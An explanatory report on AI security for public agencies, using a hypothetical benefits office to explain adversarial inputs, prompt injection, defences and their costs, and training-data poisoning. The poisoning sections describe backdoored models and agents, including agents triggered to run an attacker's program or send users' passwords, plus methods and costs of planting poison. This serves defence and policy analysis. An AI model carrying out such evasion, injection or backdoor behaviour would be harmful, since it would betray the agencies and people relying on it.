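# Security vulnerabilities in AI systems and the capacity of public agencies to assess them

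## What counts as a security vulnerability in an AI system

A vulnerability in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a weakness that an adversary can use to extract secrets from the system, make it give wrong results or put it out of service. AI systems are software and share the faults of other software. They also have weaknesses that come from learning, because developers let a system learn from data how to treat each input instead of writing this down, and even they find the outcome hard to predict. Research on the subject is about twenty years old. In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with the data a system learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces the first such attacks to 2006, when the target was software that produced signatures for detecting computer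 worms.

Public agencies run AI systems that affect what people receive from the state, buy many of these systems from private suppliers, and sometimes must judge whether systems run by others are secure. They need a working definition of a vulnerability for all of these tasks, but security practitioners do not agree on one.

### Models, weights and agents

The core of an AI system is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output such as a score, a label or a text. Most modern models are neural networks, which Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes as sets of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the output of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the answer. Training starts with arbitrary, often random, weights, which a program repeatedly adjusts to bring the model's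 outputs closer to the right ones on examples with known answers. Large language models, which produce text, are first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, then fine-tuned on a much smaller set of examples of the task they will perform. Running the finished model on new inputs is called inference.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run and alter the model. Providers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send inputs over a network, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download.

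An AI system is a model plus the software, data, sensors and people around it. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as a calendar, a mail program or a database. Rescorla gives the example of a user who wants a meeting with two colleagues. Ordinary software, called the wrapper, sends the model the request and a list of the available tools and what each one does. The model returns a structured reply that names a tool, here the one that looks up free hours. The wrapper runs the tool and sends the result back to the model without notifying the user, and the loop continues until the model produces an ordinary answer. The model therefore receives the tools' results in the same stream of text as the user's request.

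A hypothetical benefits office illustrates these terms. It pays allowances to people who cannot work, and it uses two AI systems. The first is a model that gives every new claim a fraud score. A contractor trained it on past claims that investigators had marked as honest or fraudulent, and retrains it each year on the newest decisions. The office sends claims with high scores to an investigator and delays payment. The second system is an AI agent built on a closed language model that the office rents from a provider. It reads the documents that applicants upload, such as payslips and medical letters, and updates their files.

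### What security protects, and against whom

The U.S. Code defines information security by three properties. Confidentiality means enforcing authorised limits on who may see information, including personal and proprietary data. It fails if the office's agent sends one applicant's medical letter to another. Integrity means guarding against improper change or destruction, and it fails if the agent replaces a bank account number with a fraudster's. Availability means timely and reliable access, and it fails if a malformed document sends the agent into an endless loop on the day payments are due.

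The concept of integrity has to be broadened somewhat to apply to a model. An applicant can word a claim to fool the fraud score and get the result they want without changing any of the office's records or the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues therefore define an integrity violation by its effect: the attacker forces the system to perform badly against its intended objectives and to produce outputs that suit the attacker.

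A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and a system can be judged secure only against a particular threat model. One threat model for the office is an applicant who wants a low score, has never seen the weights and can choose only what to write on the form. Another is an employee of the contractor who has the weights on a laptop. The scoring model might withstand the applicant and fail completely against the employee. Rescorla lists five parties who could subvert an AI deployment: the model provider, the sources of training data, the provider's customers, the suppliers of outside documents and the operators of outside systems that the AI system consults. The office's agent is exposed to most of them in its routine work.

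### Bugs, errors, bias and misuse

The established definition of a vulnerability comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* page quotes the definition as a weakness in the "computational logic" of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited, and whose remedy typically involves changing code. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn et al., 2023), a report on a workshop of security, AI and legal specialists, defines vulnerabilities more broadly, as any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The AI vulnerabilities it covers include weaknesses in the mathematics of the model and in how the model interacts with the rest of the system.

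*Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, distinguishes AI vulnerabilities from software bugs by whether the flaw would exist without the AI. If the benefits office's web portal shows a stranger's file to anyone who changes a digit in the address bar, removing both AI systems would not fix the flaw, so it is a software bug. Some practitioners hold that such bugs make up most of AI security. A medical letter with a hidden instruction that the agent obeys would be harmless if a clerk read the mail instead, so that flaw is an AI vulnerability. The test is less clear when the AI and the conventional software both contribute, as when the agent obeys the letter and a careless permission setting then lets it change any file in the office. The wider definition from the workshop covers that case.

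Unlike a vulnerability, an honest error involves no adversary. For example, the scoring model may give a high score to a seasonal worker whose earnings are irregular but truthfully reported. Vassilev and colleagues leave such inaccuracy out of their taxonomy, and Rescorla describes a common convention that treats misbehaviour on innocent inputs as a matter of AI safety and misbehaviour on malicious inputs as a matter of AI security. The same weakness can cause both. If the model always scores claims from one small employer too low, that is an error, but it becomes a vulnerability when somebody notices and files claims for invented jobs there.

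Bias is error that systematically affects one group, such as higher scores for applicants with foreign names. Musser and colleagues distinguish bias from vulnerabilities, though they find both especially worrying in systems that influence decisions about housing, credit or employment. Bias becomes a security matter when an attacker has caused it, for example by inserting doctored cases into the training data.

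Criminals can also use a working AI system to attack somebody else. When a fraudster forges payslips with an image generator, the target is the benefits office, and the generator is working as designed. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer has tried to block. Vassilev and colleagues include jailbreaks because the user defeats a technical restriction. OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE identifiers (2025) excludes both jailbreaks and hallucinations (confident false statements by a model). It covers only flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software and data.

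AI vendors differ in what they accept as a vulnerability. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviewed the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that did address AI, 90% accepted reports of model extraction (rebuilding a model from its answers), 80% accepted adversarial examples and 71% prompt injection, but only 27% accepted jailbreaks and 17% hallucinations. Microsoft (2023) judged prompt injection by the effect of the inserted text and did not count the ability to insert text into a prompt as a vulnerability in itself.

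The chipmaker NVIDIA goes further and argues that models themselves should hardly ever receive CVE entries. In its view, susceptibility to extraction, poisoning or adversarial queries is a property of machine learning in general, whereas the catalogue is for discrete flaws that somebody can fix, and those are in the surrounding software. NVIDIA sells AI products and has an interest in the answer, but its argument is a strong one about cataloguing, since a system administrator would learn nothing from an entry that applied to every model. The argument is much weaker for the benefits office, which has to decide whether to put such a model in charge of payments, because a fraudster can exploit a weakness that all models share as easily as a rare one.

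Even with an agreed definition, deciding whether a particular act is an attack takes judgement. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person who wears sunglasses, which make a facial recognition system less likely to identify them. The person may be trying to evade the system or just keeping the sun out of their eyes. Applicants to the office can also adapt their input to its system in different ways. One might follow a charity's advice on filling in the form clearly, while another might submit forty trial claims to learn which wording lowers the score. Which of these counts as an attack depends entirely on the office's rules.

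### Why a learned behaviour has no patch

A programmer can repair the leaking web portal by adding a line that checks who is logged in, and a test can confirm that the line works. The scoring model's blind spot for the small employer has no single location, because it arises from the interaction between the training data and the training procedure and is spread across weights that also produce all the model's correct scores.

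The contractor can retrain the model on better examples. This is cheap for a small scoring model, but Rescorla puts the cost of initially training AI models in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Later fine-tuning costs far less. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining for security may also lower performance on ordinary inputs. If an organisation updates its model continually, weaknesses may appear and disappear between versions, and a defence that works for one version may not work for the next.

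Testing cannot settle whether the repair worked either, because a model may mishandle an input that closely resembles its training examples, and many models give different answers to the same input at different times. Modern cryptography often relies on algorithms proven secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms have no equivalent proofs. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer therefore does not rule it out, although finding the prompt may take more effort than an attacker can spare.

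*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI and concludes that many are only partly patchable. It advises organisations to manage these as structural risks by limiting what the system may do and monitoring it continuously. The benefits office, for example, could let the agent propose a change of bank details but require a clerk to confirm it with the applicant by telephone. A hidden instruction could still mislead the model, but it could no longer redirect a payment unless the clerk approved the change. The drawback is that the office would knowingly keep a vulnerable system in service, which would look negligent if the vulnerability were an ordinary bug with an available patch.

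### The NIST taxonomy

In a report for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by the kind of AI system. Predictive AI assigns labels or numbers, as the office's scoring model does. Generative AI produces new content, as does the language model inside the office's agent. Within each kind, they classify attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when the attack happens.

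In the taxonomy, an attacker's goal is to break a system's availability, integrity or privacy. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, which includes jailbreaks. "Privacy" here is broader than the legal right to privacy and includes the secrecy of the model, so a competitor who copies the scoring model compromises privacy even if no applicant's data leaks.

Access means what an attacker can control or use. Some attackers control part of the training data, the training code or the weights. Others can alter the inputs to a finished model, or have only query access, the ability to send inputs and see answers. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read.

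Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it; in a black-box attack, little more than any user; and in a gray-box attack, something in between. An attacker can learn more by rebuilding a model from its answers, then studying the copy to prepare stronger attacks on the original.

The stage is either training or deployment. The study for the UK government divides the same life cycle into design, development, deployment and maintenance. Maintenance matters for the office because yearly retraining returns the system to the training stage long after it has gone live.

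| Weakness | Attacker's goal | Access | Stage | Where it enters the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Integrity | Control of the input; query access helps an attacker who lacks the weights | Deployment | The claim form, filled in so as to lower the fraud score |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | Integrity or availability; for generative AI also privacy and misuse | Part of the training data, or the model itself | Training; a backdoor also needs its trigger at deployment | Past claims that feed the yearly retraining; the supplier of the agent's language model |
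| Model theft by extraction | Privacy (of the model) | Query access | Deployment | The connection through which branch offices submit claims and receive scores |
| Leakage of training data | Privacy (of people) | Query access | Deployment | The same connection, used to learn whose past claims the model was trained on |
| Prompt injection | Any of the four | Resource control, or query access if the attacker is the user | Deployment | A document that an applicant uploads and the agent reads |

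The table has no column for the attacker's knowledge because it varies within most of the rows. An applicant, for example, can probe the scoring model blindly or with a leaked copy of the weights. The taxonomy also omits ordinary cyberattacks, so it doesn't cover someone who breaks into the contractor's server and steals the weights, though the office loses the same model. It doesn't rank the attacks or set a level of risk that an organisation should accept. Alhajjar and colleagues do rank the risks for generative AI. They place the greatest overall risk in training data, where one corruption can persist through many deployments, and also identify major exposure where users and outside documents reach the model.

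### The agency as user, buyer and overseer

As a user of AI, the benefits office is responsible for how its systems affect applicants, and it controls the practical safeguards: which tools the agent has, when a clerk must step in, and what the logs record. As a buyer, it chooses suppliers and writes contracts, and what it knows about the product depends on what those contracts require the supplier to disclose. Buyers do not always have the expertise to ask for this information. The British study, which drew on interviews with five organisations in insurance, banking and media, found that some were unaware of the AI in their own operations, and that others knew of the risks but had no staff who could assess them. This very small private-sector sample shows only that the problem occurs.

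Overseers such as data protection regulators, audit offices, cybersecurity agencies and government testing institutes judge systems that others run or sell. Like attackers, they may have anything from black-box to white-box access. An overseer that can only query a system can try red teaming, which means attacking the system with permission, but only as an outsider would. To test the scoring model against the contractor's employee who has the weights on a laptop, the overseer needs the weights too, or a contractor willing to run the test for it.

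## Adversarial inputs that change a model's decision

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a trained model give the wrong answer. Researchers also call this kind of attack evasion. At the benefits office, a fraudster could adjust the details of a false claim until its fraud score falls below the level that triggers an investigation.

The formal definition treats an input as a list of numbers, x. The model's decision is f(x), and δ is the list of changes the attacker makes. The altered input x + δ is adversarial if f(x + δ) differs from f(x) and the size of δ is at most some limit ε (epsilon). There are several ways to measure size. Under the max norm, it is the largest change to any one number, so the attacker may change every number by up to ε. Under the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one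 number reduces how much the attacker can change the others.

The limit on the size of a change is a proxy for the requirement that the correct answer stay the same, which is harder to specify. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the limit for images by the precision of the file. Digital images often store brightness in steps of 1/255 of the full range, and a classifier should not change its answer because of differences too small to record.

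### Why small changes add up

Suppose the office's scoring model is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature of a claim by a weight and adds up the results. It has 10,000 features, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A fraudster shifts each feature by 0.02, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2.0. If the office investigates only claims that score above 5.0, a claim that scored 6.5 now scores 4.5 and is paid without investigation.

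Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides the direction of each one, the average effect is zero and the typical effect is 0.0002 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.02, which is one hundredth of the effect of the aligned shifts. The effect of aligned shifts grows with the number of features, while that of random shifts grows only with its square root, so the gap widens as inputs get larger. A model that copes well with typing errors can therefore still fail badly against an adversary.

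Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. Its error rate rose to 99% when they made every pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the brightness range, choosing whichever direction increased the model's error. People can still read the altered digits easily.

To attack a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient, because the network has no single weight for each feature. The gradient lists how fast the model's error would grow as each feature increased. The fast gradient sign method, from the same paper, computes the gradient once and moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε at 0.1, it made a network misclassify 87% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Later attacks take many smaller steps and recompute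 the gradient after each.

It is less clear that this arithmetic explains why neural networks are vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are markedly less linear along the fast gradient direction than along random ones, which contradicts an assumption of the linear explanation. Vassilev and colleagues mention another explanation, that models rely on patterns humans do not perceive. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) found across many image collections and network designs that adversarial inputs become easier to build as inputs get larger, but left open whether the cause is geometry or the networks.

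A real claim form might provide 100 features rather than 10,000, and the same shifts would then lower the score by only 0.02. The fraudster also cannot shift a date of birth that the office checks against a register. Models that score short forms are therefore less exposed to this mechanism than models that process images, although a single feature with a large weight could still let a fraudster lower the score easily.

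### What the attacker needs to know

Researchers evaded linear spam filters as early as 2004. In 2013, Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. independently found that gradients could be used to build adversarial inputs efficiently, including for neural networks. Both methods were white-box attacks, because computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights.

An attacker without access to the model's weights can estimate the gradient through queries. If the system returns a score, the attacker changes the input slightly and measures how the score changes. If it returns only a decision, the attacker can start from an input that gets the desired answer and move it towards the original, stepping back whenever the decision changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

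Attackers can also train a substitute model, build adversarial inputs against it, and submit those inputs to the real system without querying it first. This often works because different models learn similar boundaries between their answers. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with two networks, one of them trained to resist attacks. Adversarial inputs built on the resistant network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, and those built on the ordinary network fooled the resistant one 19.6% of the time. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

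Publishing a model's weights makes the model much easier to fool, as happened with one used in Gmail. Gmail first checks attachments for known malware, then uses a model called Magika, among other tools, to identify the file type and send the file to a specialised scanner. Google had published Magika with the same weights that it used in production. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, so that the file could go to a scanner built for another file type. With Google's permission, they also got malware past the whole pipeline. Google has since deployed a defended version, against which a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds 20% of the time.

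An attack that alters a physical object has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. An attacker can simulate many views of the object and search for one alteration that works in most of them. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or pass as someone else, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs.

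### Three hard cases

The road-sign stickers do not fit the formal definition well. They cover a small part of the sign but change the pixels there so much that they exceed any tight limit under the max norm. A driver still reads the sign correctly, however, and the model's error is just as dangerous. The stickers count as an adversarial input because the correct answer has not changed. The size limit is only a convenient substitute for that condition, and a poor one for some inputs. Nasr and colleagues note that malware remains malware however many of its bytes the attacker rewrites. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

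Rewording a claim can be an attack or an honest correction. If an applicant invents a job and rewrites its description until the fraud score drops, the low score is wrong because the claim is still false. But a seasonal worker whose truthful claim scored too high might also reword it, on a charity's advice, and get a lower score. The formula f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) fits both cases. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) compares the model with a ground truth, a function that gives the correct answers. By that standard, only the first applicant's rewording is an attack, because the seasonal worker's moves the score closer to the correct answer. But the office cannot apply this test when a claim arrives, because it does not yet know whether the applicant is honest.

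A forged payslip is usually not an adversarial input to the scoring model. The forger has changed the stated facts, the low score would be right if those facts were true, and a clerk reading the payslip would make the same mistake. A more robust model would not help, and the office needs to check with the employer. If the office also used a model to judge whether documents are genuine, a forger who adjusted the image until it passed would have built an adversarial input, because the correct answer for that model would be "forged". A payslip with hidden text that gives orders to the office's agent is a different attack, called prompt injection.

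### Defences and what they cost

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on randomly altered digits left the error rate at 86% or more, as one would expect if random changes cancel out.

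Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 models from a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Its accuracy fell to 75.28% under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design, the average loss on ordinary images was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the limit on the attack's changes. The range was similar, from 4 to 14 points, in the roughly half of comparisons where the designs matched exactly. A fraud model might lose more or less than these image models. If the office scored 100,000 claims a year, a loss of five points would mean 5,000 more wrong decisions, many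 of them about honest applicants, even if nobody ever attacked the model.

Many other defences have failed once attackers took them into account. Some try to destroy the attacker's changes by transforming the input before it reaches the model, for example by compressing an image or adding noise. An attacker who knows about the transformation can calculate changes that survive it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested this on images of web-shop pages of the kind AI agents read. With image compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

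Other defences make the gradient useless to attackers without removing the adversarial inputs. They do well in tests that rely on gradients until someone finds a substitute for the gradient. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), this is why the standard set of attacks tends to overstate the robustness of defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have bypassed more than 50 defences from leading venues. Breaking a defence used to require an expert, but that is changing. In early 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues) reported that an agent built on a language model could break 13% of real published defences by itself, and that a stronger model could break 21%. Models have improved greatly since then, so today's could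 probably break far more.

Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a given limit can alter a model's decision, so new attacks within that limit cannot defeat it. The proof is simple for the linear fraud score. If no feature can shift by more than 0.02, the score cannot move by more than 2.0, so a claim that scores 7.5 will stay above the threshold of 5.0. A claim that scores 6.5 cannot be certified, because a drop of 2.0 would take it below the threshold. For neural networks, one method is to design the network so that its output can never change faster than a known rate. Dividing the margin of a decision by that rate gives a size of change that the decision is certain to withstand. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this method to a model with two billion weights and tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The model classified 57.0% of the images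 correctly and could certify 41.2% as both correct and stable, for changes with a Euclidean size of up to 36/255. Within that limit, an attacker who altered only one colour value of one pixel could change it by 36 of its 255 steps. For a limit of 1, enough to take that value from black to full brightness, a second model classified 41.0% of the images correctly and could certify 22.4%.

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. The defender runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn it, because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs overlap heavily. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) certified correct answers for 56% of ImageNet images within a radius of 0.14 (about 36/255), using 2,000 runs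 of the model per image. Earlier work used up to 100,000 runs, and according to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 images in this way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

Certification is getting faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of nearly ten times. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduced the certification step to a single run, but with a weaker guarantee that the method wrongly approves at most 5% of inputs on average. This limit applies when the original inputs resemble those used to calibrate the method. A fraudster can choose which false claim to file and look for one that the method wrongly approves, so the guarantee would be less useful to the benefits office than to an operator with no determined opponents. Even the strict certificates guarantee only that a decision is stable, so a false claim that the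 model scored low from the start can have a valid certificate.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attackers try to fool these systems, mostly by simple means that don't require computing a model's gradients. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verified identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. The count includes only attempts the company noticed, so it doesn't show how many others succeeded. Some did succeed. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

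Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of phishing (fake pages that steal passwords) had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same group's finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Published "real-world" attacks are often demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed a collection of them and found that academics had carried out some without malice, and that others would not have served any plausible attacker's goals.

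This evidence probably undercounts sophisticated attacks. The phishing sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, but gradient attacks often leave a model confident in its wrong answer, and the sample would have missed those. Many practitioners would also not recognise an attack. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common types. Still, Nasr and colleagues, who built a strong attack on a production system, agree that real adversaries very rarely use gradient attacks. They cite the usual explanation that an easier method is almost always available.

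Lack of access also limits attackers. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. The figure rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. Most of the published black-box attacks that the paper compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but 36.5% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries and 15.6% allowed fewer than 100. About as many set no limit. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely online, and the survey asked about outsiders, so it shows little about public agencies or attacks by staff.

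Staff at the benefits office may pose a greater risk than applicants. An applicant gets one answer per claim, perhaps after weeks, and forty trial claims from one address would attract attention. A branch office clerk who can submit claims and see their scores immediately could test a thousand variations in an afternoon and sell the wording that works.

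## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Data poisoning corrupts what a model learns, so the damage lasts until somebody retrains or withdraws the model. An attacker who uses adversarial inputs, by contrast, has to prepare one for every decision they want to change.

### Degradation, targeted errors and triggers

The most basic kind of poisoning makes a model worse at everything it does. If a saboteur swapped the labels "honest" and "fraudulent" on a random tenth of the benefits office's past claims, the next retraining would make fraud scores less accurate for everybody. The damage depends on the share of the data that the attacker corrupts. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. The office would probably notice, because the model's accuracy would fall on any ordinary test.

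Targeted poisoning causes errors only in particular cases. A corrupt investigator could mark every false claim from one invented employer as honest. The retrained model would then give low scores to later claims from that employer, but its overall accuracy would hardly change.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For almost every ordinary input, a backdoored model gives the same answer as a model trained on clean data would, but when the input contains the trigger, it gives the answer the attacker chose. The investigator could plant a backdoor by marking fraudulent claims as honest whenever they contain the phrase "since the spring thaw", and then sell the phrase. Buyers could put it in any false claim without needing to probe the model for weak spots.

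### How poison gets in

Developers take most of the text for training language models from the open web, where anyone can publish. Some data sets list only the web addresses of their contents, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and put new material at the listed addresses. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, in this way for about $60.

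Attackers could also plant text more widely, through website comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many planted comments would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled web pages. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, which automated software could do. The researchers worked on stored copies of pages, so they didn't test whether site moderators would have deleted the comments.

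Other ways of poisoning training data require more access. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) advise developers to be especially careful with data bought from outside suppliers. They expect fine-tuning data to be harder for attackers to reach, because most of it is private, but also less carefully vetted. If a developer trains on user ratings, attackers could prompt the model to give bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up.

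The party that trains a model has the most freedom to poison it. An outsider must keep the poisoned share of the training data small to avoid notice, but *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder can poison any share of the data, or all of it. The builder could also mount a conventional software attack by hiding malware in the model's files.

### The 250-document experiment

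Researchers used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made large models seem safer, because an attacker would have to supply an enormous amount of text to make up 0.1% of their data. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in October 2025.

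Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

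The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded writing. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet they worked about equally well on both.

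Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the success of a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, the team fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

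An attacker needs about as many poisoned documents to plant a backdoor through a large training set as through a small one, probably because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so the model learns nothing from them that contradicts the poisoned ones. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. Proportions do matter for poisoning that degrades a model, because the clean and poisoned examples conflict on the same inputs. For backdoors, a bigger training set may even help the attacker by offering more places to put the poisoned documents.

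The study has limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and less useful to an attacker than stealing data. The largest model tested was small by commercial standards. Banerjee and Aarne assume a leading model has 5 trillion weights, nearly 400 times as many. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

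### More complex behaviours

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), including several authors from Anthropic, tested a more dangerous behaviour in a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights and then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. With 250 poisoned documents, it failed in every model they tried. With 2,500, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, even when given 32 attempts at each.

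The attack became effective when 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. The largest model then ran the command in about half of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user might type innocently. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, at 10.5%. The backdoor survived three stages of clean fine-tuning.

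These results don't refute the 2025 study, but they show that 250 documents is not a general threshold. They also leave open whether the number of documents still determines whether an attack succeeds for complex behaviour. With the rare string, 50,000 documents gave 20.8% success in a medium-sized model and 0.8% in a larger one trained on more text. The extra text may have diluted the poisoned documents, or the difference may be chance, since each figure comes from a single training run and results varied widely between runs.

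In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter for complex behaviour too. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to send the user's passwords to an attacker once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 training runs, no attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when these were nearly half of the data. From about 1,000, most attempts succeeded. The share of poisoned examples instead affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When they outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also attacked without the trigger, which made them easier to catch.

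Evidence is mixed on how model size affects whether poisoning survives later fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models ten or more times larger kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues found instead that backdoors were stronger in larger models at every stage of fine-tuning.

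### What an audit of the data can find

Suppose a training set of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and an auditor reads one million documents chosen at random. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance of missing all of them is 0.999 to the 250th power, or about 78%, so the auditor has about a 22% chance of finding at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to read about 12 million documents.

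The auditor must also recognise the poison. Gibberish is easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues hid their poison in ordinary technical prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. This was less conspicuous than imitating the agent's conversations, and far more effective.

Automated filters can check every document, but they have to be extremely accurate. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker can submit 250,000 to get 250 through. If it also wrongly rejects one clean document in a thousand, it discards a million out of every billion clean documents. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which a language model failed to identify the poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

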